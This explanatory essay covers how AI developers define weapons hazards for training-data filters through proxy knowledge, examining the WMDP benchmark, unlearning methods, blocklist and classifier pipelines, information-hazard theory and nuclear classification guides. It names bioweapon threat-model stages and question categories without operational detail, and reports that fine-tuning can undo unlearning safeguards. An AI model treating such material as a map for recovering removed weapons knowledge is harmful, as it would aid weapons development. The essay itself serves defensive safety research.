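# Defining weapons hazards for AI training-data filters through proxy knowledge

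## Why can the hazard not simply be written down?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, a computer processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nobody chooses the facts one by one. If the text includes enough chemistry, the model will be able to answer chemistry questions, and if some of that chemistry is relevant to weapons, it may be able to answer questions about weapons too.

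A pretraining filter removes documents or passages from the training text before the main training begins. Researchers had already altered training data to reduce toxic language and leaks of private information, and two groups later reported filters aimed at weapons knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described work at the AI company Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covered only biology.

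Both groups had to decide what counts as dangerous before they could remove anything. The most direct method, collecting or writing real weapons instructions and filtering for similar text, would create the hazard the filter is meant to reduce. Specifiers, the people who draw up the definition, therefore use proxies, which are knowledge, documents or questions that are related to the hazardous content but safer to write down. The target hazard is the weapons knowledge they want the model to lack. The hazard definition is the set of criteria, labelled examples and tests that together determine what a filter treats as dangerous.

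### How a filter decides

A publisher with 1,000 recipes, 100 of which contain nuts, might want a model that knows nothing about cooking with nuts. The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for removal or further review. It is fast but crude. Blocking "nut" removes recipes with doughnuts, nutmeg or butternut squash, but misses pecan pie and marzipan.

A classifier usually does better. This is a program that scores each document, here between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to a class. It learns to do this from examples already labelled "nuts" or "no nuts". The filter removes every document that scores above a chosen value, called the classifier threshold. Suppose that 100 recipes in the collection contain nuts, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags 120 recipes, 90 of which contain nuts. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that belong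 to the class, is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the class that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. If the publisher raises the threshold to 0.9, the filter flags only 60 recipes, 57 of which contain nuts, so precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 57%. The collection now loses 3 harmless recipes instead of 30, but 43 nut recipes remain in it instead of 10.

The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. O'Brien and colleagues considered it worse to miss hazardous documents than to lose harmless biology text, so they deliberately over-filtered. One version of their filter checked every document against a blocklist, then sent those with at least two listed terms to a classifier. More than 90% of documents passed the blocklist and skipped the slower classifier.

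Chen and colleagues scored their whole corpus with a small classifier and compared several thresholds. They measured the effect with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance performance, (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25). The lost third is only about three percentage points because the model was not far above chance before filtering. They found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities.

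Could a developer train on everything and take the dangerous part out later? The name for that is unlearning: changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The creators of WMDP, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a method that needs two collections of text, a forget corpus that stands for the hazard and a retain corpus of benign material. Their procedure minimises the sum

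L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The first term scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget text by pushing it towards a fixed random direction. The second penalises any change in the model's internal activity on the retain text, and α sets the weight of this penalty. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but performance on introductory virology dropped sharply.

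Unlearning has also proved fragile. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid protections that developers had added to finished models. Their own filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. This is a strong argument for filtering the data first, but filtering also makes the definition of the hazard matter more. A developer can correct a mistake in an unlearning corpus by repeating an adjustment that takes fairly little compute, while correcting one in a pretraining filter may mean pretraining the model again.

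### Three places where a proxy enters

In the recipe example, the publisher first needs written criteria for what counts as a nut. Coconut is a hard case, and so is the peanut, which botanists class as a legume but most people with allergies would want removed. The classifier then needs labelled recipes to learn from. Finally, someone has to ask the trained model about nuts to check whether the filtering worked. Anyone defining a hazard that cannot safely be written down can use a substitute at any of these steps, and the two weapons studies did so at all three.

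| | Nut recipes | Chen and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A rule on coconut and peanuts | A "constitution", meaning written rules on what content to flag | A list of terms that a language model drew from biology papers |
| Labelled examples | Recipes marked "nuts" or "no nuts" | Documents that a language model wrote to order, for judging the classifiers | Papers that experts had marked as proxy material or as general biology |
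| Test | Questions about nuts | WMDP questions | The biology part of WMDP |

Suppose the publisher may not write or keep any nut recipes, so it uses recipes with sunflower and sesame seeds, the closest substitute, as its labelled examples. The resulting classifier might find seed recipes with 98% precision and 98% recall. Those figures would be accurate for seed recipes, but they would not measure how many nut recipes the filter catches, and the publisher could not measure that itself because it has no labelled nut recipes.

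The substitutes used to build a filter and to test it can also come from one source. Li and colleagues collected biology papers used to write their benchmark questions. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms from that collection, then tested the filtered models on the same questions. A good result shows that the filter removed what the questions cover, but it is weaker evidence about weapons knowledge found in neither the papers nor the questions.

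### Reasons for keeping the real content off the page

The first reason is that a written description of the hazard could help an attacker. Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types matter here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea, even one that is already public.

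Even a few hundred labelled passages could help an adversary, although most of the text a pretraining filter works on is already on the open web. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective, and an adversary has to search for a good one. A training set for a hazard classifier would spare them much of that search, because experts would have picked the dangerous passages out of millions of harmless ones and labelled them.

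*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a team that assembled an animal virus from synthetic DNA. The experiment was physically harmless, and specialists already knew it was possible, but news stories then explained the implications to readers who would probably never have made the connection themselves. Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of the creators of WMDP, applied this lesson to his own article. He complains that hazardous details are easy to find online, but he gives no references and tells the reader that this is deliberate.

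Documents still vary greatly in how much they add. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests judging a piece of information by what it adds to what is already widely available. It compares misuse to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish. By that standard, a textbook page adds almost nothing, while a carefully checked set of worked weapons examples could add a lot.

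Export law may also restrict what can be written down. Li and colleagues sought outside legal advice on whether even their deliberately milder questions complied with the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations. They had already dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two further experts had checked each biology and chemistry question.

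Nuclear information is under tighter control. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) treats new information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as classified until an official decides otherwise. The government can also classify information that private people produced without a government contract, although only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision. A large number of unclassified items can become classified as a compilation if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. People who build training datasets aim for careful selection and completeness, so a dataset made entirely of unclassified items could in principle be classified.

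The last reason is a shortage of qualified people. WMDP's questions, which are only proxies, required specialist writers, at least two expert checks each and more than $200,000. Fewer people could describe the target hazard itself, and in the nuclear field many of them are not allowed to help. The Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone with access to classified nuclear information from confirming the technical accuracy or classification status of suspect material in the open literature, because a comment would tell readers which material is real. Labelling web pages for a public filter would amount to such a confirmation. That leaves the work to engineers without clearance, who cannot be sure which pages matter.

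### Why a definition can leak

Publishing precise criteria for what the filter should remove would reveal which information matters, even if the criteria contained no recipes. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Hiding information can also help an adversary, who may notice the effort and infer that the secret is worth having. His example from publishing is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

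Lewis and colleagues cite more serious precedents. When states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and it developed and used its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. These cases concern a whole category of weapon and predate training-data filtering, so they don't show how much a blocklist would reveal, though a blocklist would be far more specific than a treaty.

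Esvelt proposed screening orders of synthetic DNA against a list of hazardous sequences kept private even from the people who compile it. Each expert would add sequences without seeing the others' entries, and computers would compare scrambled versions of the orders and entries. This works because the comparison looks for exact matches between short fragments. Two pages of text, however, can give the same instructions with hardly a phrase in common, so a text filter has to recognise meaning, and for that it needs criteria or examples that somebody has written out.

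Governments have handled this problem for decades with classification guides, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as detailed written instructions that identify explicitly whether specific information is classified. These guides define the hazard for human readers, and the definition is very long. In a review of its guidance, the Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 guides, 88 of which held 3,374 separate topics on national security information alone.

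The guides can themselves be secret. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) provides for an official repository of guides up to Secret but excludes Top Secret ones. It also allows for guides whose existence is classified. Under a U.S. Navy instruction, staff mark each part of a classified guide with its own classification level. Even when Energy Department guides are unclassified, agencies must limit them to people with a need to know under the Code of Federal Regulations.

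One such guide became partly public in 2006, when Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists obtained the Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005) through a freedom-of-information request. Officials had deleted passages that they described as unclassified but sensitive, so the department withheld part of the description of its secrets as well as the secrets themselves. In their covering letter, they argued that disclosure would give terrorists access to the methodology that protects the information.

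### The price of vagueness

The public gets an outline instead. The Code of Federal Regulations lists six areas of nuclear information that officials presume to be classified and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified, including basic science. One of the six covers details of the "critical steps or components" in making nuclear material. That description is safe to publish, but it is too vague to use in a filter because it doesn't specify which steps are critical. The regulation also treats these categories as starting points and allows exceptions to both lists.

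Every hazard definition faces this trade-off, because a vaguer definition is safer to share but harder to apply. The Department of Defense tells the writers of its guides to describe each item clearly and specifically, and warns that users given too little detail will interpret the guide in their own way and classify too much or too little. For a filter, flagging too much means low precision and flagging too little means low recall. A well-known example from biology is "gain of function", a label for experiments that give an organism new abilities. The 2021 article *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says the term is so broad that it applies to most microbiological research, even to growing cells in a dish. A filter that applied the term literally would remove much of microbiology.

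More precise wording does not guarantee good coverage either. Lewis and colleagues describe a US policy on dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The policy applied only to work that involved an organism on a fixed list and fell under one of seven types of experiment. An official can apply such a rule in minutes, but it is easy to think of hazardous work that falls outside it. In their view, no clear line separates harmful biology from the rest, and much of biology requires case-by-case judgement. A specifier who draws a line anyway will have to accept that it misses some hazardous work and catches some harmless work.

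Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Lewis and colleagues review a case in which scientists reported an apparently new toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote was known. The restriction probably slowed work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original report on how much the toxin differed from known ones and whether existing antidotes worked. A secret hazard definition has the same weakness, because few people can check it for errors.

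Even the people who hold the definition can easily check only part of it. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that the samples matched what they meant to remove, which is evidence of good precision. Recall depends on the documents the filter let through, and nobody wants to write the reliable set of truly hazardous texts needed to measure it.

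## How are proxy questions chosen?

Both filtering studies tested their models on WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in March 2024 with a group of outside specialists. The project's funding proposal, Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, already contains the central idea, which is to collect knowledge that a person needs before doing something dangerous but that is safe to publish by itself. The main risk, according to the proposal, is that the hired consultants would write general biology and chemistry questions instead, which would make the dataset useless for unlearning.

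### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues began with threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. In the biology model, the attacker plans, then repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning until release. In the cybersecurity model, the attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness, writes and uses code to exploit it, and then keeps control of the machine. The chemistry model covers the steps from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon.

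Academics and consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They made the questions multiple-choice so that a computer could mark the answers, which makes the test easy for other researchers to repeat. They kept mostly to offensive knowledge because a model that had lost defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, would be less useful to people trying to prevent harm.

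The final version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Cybersecurity makes up more than half, so an average over the whole set would depend more on hacking questions than on biology questions. Within cybersecurity, 1,242 questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, and only 20 concern gathering information. Li and colleagues focused the questions on exploit writing because it is often the hardest stage and because a finished exploit can spread to people with far less skill.

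The biology questions fall into six categories, most of which belong to a particular stage of the threat model.

| Category | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism | Past programmes and attacks, from public sources | Planning, release |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on making existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease | Planning |
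| Viral vector research | Viruses adapted as carriers, as in gene therapy | Planning |
| Reverse genetics and easy editing | Reconstructing and altering viruses | Building |
| Expanding access | How people with little skill might obtain what they need | Building |
| Dual-use virology | Virology with both legitimate and harmful uses | Not stated |

Enhanced pathogens account for 233 questions, viral vectors and dual-use virology for 228 each, and expanding access for 135. The other two categories together contain the remaining 449.

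This list has deliberate gaps. Li and colleagues say they cannot name every area of dual-use biology in a public benchmark, and they added nothing to the historical material on the release of pandemic agents. A filter that copied their six categories would have the same gaps, and an outsider could not tell where all of them are.

### Too dangerous or too ordinary

Experts from at least two different organisations checked each question for quality. In a separate review for sensitive content, each expert flagged questions according to their own view of the risks, and one flag was enough to remove a question. The biology and chemistry questions had two more reviewers because most of the concerns were about those subjects. The export-control review came last.

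Adding experts makes a large difference when a single objection is enough to block a question. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of flagging a borderline question. One expert would let it through 70% of the time, but four experts judging independently would all let it through only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The real gain is probably smaller, because experts with similar training tend to miss the same things. The rule also errs towards caution, because the most cautious expert can block a question that the others would accept.

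This review removed 122 biology questions, so the public set lacks the questions its reviewers thought closest to the target hazard. Other questions turned out to be too far from the hazard. According to the project's notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the team deleted some biology questions in April 2024 for "insufficient dual-use potential", after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cut some cybersecurity questions that were too long. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the final set has 489 fewer. So the risk named in the funding proposal occurred, at least on a small scale, even though each question had passed two expert checks.

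Only a fairly narrow range of questions avoids both kinds of mistake, which helps explain why the set cost more than $200,000, or about $50 for each question in the first release. Anjali Gopal, a biosecurity researcher who worked on the set, told TIME that much of the experts' effort went into finding questions that tested for dangerous knowledge but were safe to publish.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

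A question in this band can cover a precursor to the target hazard (something a person learns or does on the way to it), a neighbour (a similar but less dangerous item in the same field), or a component (one of the hazard's parts). Each relation gives a different reason to infer that a model without the proxy knowledge also lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Suppose the recipe publisher now wants a model that cannot explain how to make a three-tier wedding cake, but the publisher may not write or keep any recipe for one. Baking a plain sponge is a precursor. If everyone who can make the wedding cake has that skill, someone who lacks it cannot make the cake. Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to viruses, treating research on enhancing known pathogens as a precursor to developing new ones. They expect that unlearning how to enhance known pathogens would also remove "a large subset" of the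 knowledge about developing new ones.

The inference fails if there is another way to make the cake, such as buying the sponges or building the tiers from fruit cake. It can also fail because a language model doesn't have to learn things in the order people do. A model could memorise one complete wedding-cake recipe, including instructions for the sponge, and still do badly on general questions about sponges.

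Some proxy questions test neighbouring knowledge, which is related to the hazardous knowledge but isn't a prerequisite for it. The inference from one to the other is therefore only statistical. Both tend to be covered in the same books and in similar language, so a model that knows nothing about the neighbouring topic probably knows little about the hazardous one. Li and colleagues give the example of chemistry, where questions on a single topic, such as synthesis, vary widely in how hazardous they are. The specialists therefore collected questions near the boundary of what is sensitive.

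If 100 books describe wedding cakes and 80 of them also describe birthday cakes, removing every book that describes birthday cakes leaves 20 books on wedding cakes. Those 20 could well be the worst ones to miss, since a manual for professional wedding bakers is unlikely to cover birthday cakes.

Icing is one component of a tiered cake, along with the sponge and the hidden rods that hold up the tiers. The inference here is that the cake requires every component, so removing one is enough. If a model has a 90% chance of knowing about each component, and these chances are independent, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of knowing about all three. Cutting its chance of knowing about icing to 10% lowers that to 8% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

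Substitutes undo most of that gain. If marzipan would work as well as icing, and the model also has a 90% chance of knowing about it, removing knowledge of icing lowers the total only from 80% to 74%. The user may also already know how to ice a cake and need help only with the rest.

Filtering out knowledge of a weapon's components also removes harmless knowledge, because most components have other uses. Li and colleagues met this problem with cyberweapons, which need a way to spread, a trigger and a harmful payload. They wrote questions only about components that are mainly offensive. This protects ordinary computing knowledge but leaves knowledge of dual-use components in the model.

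### Green, yellow and red

Li and colleagues also sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. Yellow is specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology, and includes everything in WMDP. Red is the target hazard, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They claim that removing yellow knowledge also removes red knowledge, so nobody has to write the red knowledge down.

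Yellow knowledge can be a precursor to red knowledge, a neighbour of it, or a component of it. Only precursors fit the single scale that the colours suggest, with red at the top and yellow just below. Removing yellow knowledge therefore removes red knowledge only to the extent that the inference behind each proxy holds.

A pretraining filter needs more than this claim about knowledge, because it works on documents. Even if nobody could use red knowledge without yellow knowledge, a classifier trained on yellow documents would remove a red document only if it resembled the yellow ones in ways the classifier detects. A short, informal set of instructions, for example, might look nothing like a virology paper.

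The main evidence for the claim is that models scored about the same on the 122 withheld biology questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The lower boundary, between yellow and green, was less reliable. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. The virology and computer security tests cover introductory material that belongs in the green level, and the model lost much of it because it was close to what the team wanted to remove.

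### How papers became labels

The questions test for yellow knowledge, but unlearning it also requires text. For biology, Li and colleagues built a forget corpus and a retain corpus from papers in PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. The forget corpus contains papers that the specialists had used to write the questions. The retain corpus is a sample of papers from across general biology. The team excluded papers in the forget corpus from this sample and used keywords to exclude others on the topics of the questions.

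This method saves work because the experts' reading for one task supplies the labels for another. But papers entered the forget corpus because they had been useful to question writers, so the labels record usefulness for writing questions, which is slightly different from danger. The description of the method mentions no further check on whether each paper as a whole was hazardous. Most scientific papers contain an introduction, standard methods and references that would be harmless anywhere else, and this text gets the "forget" label too.

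For cybersecurity, the team did apply such a check. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages using a list of keywords, then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 9. The team instructed the model to give high scores only to text detailed enough to let a reader carry out hacking, not to text that was merely about it. The resulting corpus has about 1,000 entries, compared with about 24,500 in the biology forget corpus, according to *WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's page for the released data.

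That is about 19 biology entries for every biology question, so many of the papers probably contain material that no question tests. The team excluded papers on the question topics from the retain corpus, which kept out hazardous material but also harmless papers on the same topics, which are the hard ones to classify. A classifier trained on the two collections would learn from specialist virology labeled as hazardous and general biology labeled as harmless, with few examples of harmless virology.

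In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles instead of the biology retain corpus because their method worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. They acknowledge that, with this choice, the procedure could not determine exactly what to keep. This may account for part of the loss in virology. They released the subject-specific collections for others to use.

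Access to the biology forget corpus is restricted, even though it consists of published papers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to build WMDP, asks researchers to apply, list their collaborators and agree not to pass the corpus on. The sensitive information is which papers were selected, which fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard.

### What the scores mean

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. They don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

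GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when WMDP appeared, answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, but TIME noted that research at the time had found it no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet. Models can also score well from memory, since many of the biology questions are based on open-access papers that were probably in their training data. They can answer some other questions from the answer options alone.

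The other half of the rule depends on the three relations. A low score is good evidence of safety if the model lacks a precursor or component that has no substitute, but weaker evidence if it lacks a neighbour. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told TIME that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe, which is a stronger claim than a set of neighbours could justify. Li and colleagues are more careful, warning in their list of limitations that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, partly because the questions stay the same while threats change.

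They also suggest examining high-scoring models more closely, for instance by having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from them. This suits a test whose high scores are ambiguous. This approach would still miss a dangerous model that scored low, so it relies on the same inferences as before.

### Why chemistry stayed in the models

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. According to TIME, they judged that dangerous knowledge is more closely tied to ordinary knowledge in chemistry than in the other two subjects, and that dangerous chemistry could enable less harm.

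The chemistry set fits the first of these. General knowledge of the materials and their properties is the largest of its eight categories, with 127 of the 408 questions. A question near the boundary can help estimate how much a model knows without doing any damage, but removing everything that resembles it from the training data would also remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Unlearning biology and cybersecurity left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged at 45.8% and lowered that of Yi-34B, a larger model, only from 58.6% to 55.4%. A developer worried about chemical weapons therefore cannot expect much protection from the biology and cybersecurity corpora.

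Biology is the subject in which Li and colleagues think removal makes most sense. Most knowledge of cybersecurity is useful to defenders as well as attackers, whereas a model can lose the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. Later researchers have kept to similar choices. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes all three subjects, but its combined measure of forgetting uses only two of them:

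Forget accuracy = √((biology accuracy² + cybersecurity accuracy²) / 2).

### Is knowledge the real obstacle?

One objection to the whole biology set is that knowledge may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, which also takes materials and equipment. If those are the main obstacle, a model that answers every question correctly adds little danger, and removing the knowledge would hinder legitimate science with almost no gain in safety.

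Li and colleagues give three replies. First, the bottleneck may not last, because laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories are making biological work more accessible. Anthropic similarly argues that cheaper synthetic DNA, standard kits and widely available equipment may already have lowered some of the material barriers. Second, some knowledge helps people get around the bottleneck, which is why WMDP has a category on expanding access. Third, knowledge of more dangerous agents increases the expected harm even if materials remain scarce. Expected harm is the chance that an attempt succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do, so greater damage raises it even when the chance of success stays the same.

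The last reply works only if p is above zero, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks the material barriers are complete. Few barriers are complete, though, and the second reply describes one way through them. Together, the three replies are a reasonable argument for testing knowledge, but they do not establish how much a given score changes p. Li and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would give useful and timely help to someone planning or carrying out an attack.

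## What does a filter built from proxy papers remove?

O'Brien and colleagues used the papers in Li and colleagues' forget corpus to decide what to exclude from a new language model's training data. Other developers had said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but none had specified precisely what or how much they removed. O'Brien and colleagues published enough for an outsider to trace the filtering process from the first label to some of the removed documents.

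The team pretrained its models on about 410 million web documents, then trained them on about 89 million documents in a shorter stage it calls annealing. Half of the annealing text came from the web, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and collections of practice tasks. The team included more science than usual so that an unfiltered model would do well on WMDP's biology questions, which made the effect of filtering easier to see.

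### From papers to a list of words

To build the blocklist, the team started with 15,231 proxy papers. They gave each one to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to list the specialised scientific terms. They asked for the names of organisms, diseases, compounds, methods and units, and for words rare outside the scientific literature. They did not ask which terms were related to danger, so a paper on a worrying virus could contribute the name of a standard laboratory kit or a type of immune cell as well as the name of the virus.

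The team first considered danger in the next step, when it showed Llama each term by itself and asked whether the term was relevant to biological risk. A term qualified if it matched any item on a list of criteria. That list is blacked out in the published prompt, so readers can't see what the team counted as a risk.

The last test compared proxy papers with general biology papers. If P is the number of proxy papers that contain a term and G is the number of general biology papers that contain it, the term stayed on the list when

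P / (P + G) ≥ 0.4.

The recipe publisher from earlier, who has to use seed recipes in place of nut recipes, could apply the same rule. If "tahini" appears in 40 seed recipes and 10 others, its share is 80% and it stays. "Oven" appears in 90 seed recipes and 310 others, so its share is 22.5% and it goes. "Granola" appears in 20 seed recipes and 30 others, so its share is exactly 40%, just enough to stay, even though most of the recipes that mention it contain no seeds.

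The 40% rule is stricter than it looks, because the team had almost four times as many benign documents as proxy papers. A term equally common in both would have a share of only about 20%. To reach 40%, a term has to be about two and a half times as common in the proxy papers as in the benign documents.

The problem with G is that Li and colleagues' keyword exclusions left few harmless papers on the question topics in the general biology collection. Suppose a term appears in 40 proxy papers and 160 harmless ones, a share of 20%. If the keywords excluded 110 of the harmless papers, the share rises to 40/90, or 44%, and the term gets onto the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues could not easily correct for this, because Li and colleagues had not published their keywords or said which papers led to which questions.

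The process left 6,178 terms, and the team published a random sample of 100. Some are virus names. Others come from across biology and medicine, such as "bioinformatics", the analysis of biological data by computer, and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. Infection with the Zika virus during pregnancy can cause microcephaly, so the word probably came from papers on Zika, but parents, doctors and charities also use it.

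The sample also includes "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance", the monitoring of viruses in a population. Li and colleagues' questions mostly left out defensive knowledge, but a list of words taken from the underlying papers doesn't preserve that distinction. People who study how a virus spreads use much the same vocabulary as people who try to stop it.

### Two terms are enough

The strong filter deleted every document with two or more blocklisted terms from both the pretraining data and the later-stage data. The weak filter also deleted these documents from the pretraining data, but it passed those in the later-stage data to a classifier, which could clear them.

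Requiring two blocklisted terms keeps the filter from removing a document that mentions only one in passing. But the rule ignores document length, so longer documents are more likely to be removed. With a blocklist of nut words, the filter would remove a novel that mentions marzipan in chapter 2 and a walnut in chapter 30, but keep a one-line recipe for roasted almonds.

The main advantage of this rule is that it takes little computation. A text search needs no expensive hardware, and even the most thorough version of the pipeline, which used the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

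### Where the classifier's labels came from

The team trained the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, to sort text into two classes. The training set contained 198,184 documents, with labels from three sources.

| Source of the examples | Proxy | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with labels from Li and colleagues | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Copies rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
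| Web documents with labels from Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The benign examples included texts on economics, law, physics and chemistry, along with Li and colleagues' corpus on hacking. Li and colleagues had used that corpus to represent a hazard, but this classifier was trained to keep such text because its only target was biology.

O'Brien and colleagues made the rewritten copies because nearly all their labelled documents were scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear on the web as a lecture transcript, a news article or a set of exam questions. They had a Llama model turn each proxy paper, and a sample of the benign ones, into a lecture, an exam and an article. They asked for lectures with a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and cues for slides, and told the model to keep all technical terms and numbers in both the lectures and the articles.

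Copies made up about two thirds of the proxy examples but only a seventh of the benign ones. As a result, 71% of all the copies in the training set carried the proxy label. A classifier could learn to flag text because it reads like a model-written lecture, whatever its topic. The team did not report a test for this.

The third source was real web text. The team took 74,865 web documents that the blocklist had caught and asked Llama whether each contained proxy knowledge. They told it to flag borderline cases and to lean towards flagging technical text related to COVID, since technical work on the COVID virus overlaps with much of the virology in the proxy papers. But that instruction is also part of the hazard definition, because one line in a prompt moved the boundary for a whole subject. No expert looked at the individual documents.

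Even with these instructions, Llama flagged only 8,538 of the documents (11%) as containing proxy knowledge.

### A threshold close to zero

The weak filter removed every document that the classifier scored above 0.0105. If the score were an accurate probability, the filter would delete documents that had a 98% chance of being harmless.

That can still be sensible if a missed document does far more harm than a lost one. Let p be the probability that a document belongs to the target class, M the cost of missing it if it does, and H the cost of losing it if it does not. Removing the document is the better choice when

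p · M > (1 − p) · H.

The two sides are equal at p = H / (H + M). Setting p to 0.0105 gives M/H = 0.9895/0.0105, or about 94, so the threshold makes sense for someone who thinks missing a proxy document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. At a threshold of 0.5, the two mistakes would count equally.

O'Brien and colleagues report that they chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the later-stage data, rather than setting it by weighing consequences in this way. This kind of rule fixes how much text is removed, regardless of how much dangerous text the collection contains. The scores are also unlikely to be accurate probabilities, because proxy documents made up about a third of the training examples but make up a much smaller share of the web.

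Long documents have more chances of being removed by mistake. The classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the team divided long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If each chunk of a harmless document had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a document with 20 chunks would have an 18% chance of removal (1 − 0.99²⁰).

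### How much text went

The team also trained a version with the threshold at 0.5, using the classifier in both stages. The three versions removed very different amounts.

| Filter | Share of pretraining documents removed | Share of later-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (blocklist alone) | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak (classifier in the later stage only, threshold 0.0105) | 8.42% | 4.96% |
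| Classifier in both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter is therefore weaker than the strong one only in the later stage. In pretraining, which used ten times as much text, both filters removed the same documents.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 and using the classifier throughout cut the share of pretraining documents removed to a ninth, from 8.42% to 0.94%. The classifier therefore confirmed about 11% of the web documents that the blocklist had caught. Llama had flagged almost exactly the same share, as expected, since the classifier learned from Llama's labels. O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained with this filter but published no test results for it, so they did not show whether the other 7.5% of documents needed to be removed.

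### Precision and recall on two test sets

The team tested the blocklist on two sets of held-out documents. The first contained documents from Li and colleagues' collections and rewritten copies of them. The second also included web documents that Llama had labeled.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' documents and copies | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44.02% | 98.21% |

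The team concluded from the high recall that the filter probably removes the vast majority of proxy documents. But the blocklist's precision on the first test set was only 58.28%. Given the published sizes of the test collections, this implies that it caught about 6,900 of some 12,900 benign documents, or 53%, so it does not separate dangerous biology from the rest very well.

The recall figures should also be interpreted with care. The terms came from proxy papers, and the test used other papers from the same collection, along with copies rewritten under instructions to keep the technical vocabulary. A list of technical terms should do well on such text, but it could do much worse on a page that gives the same information in everyday language.

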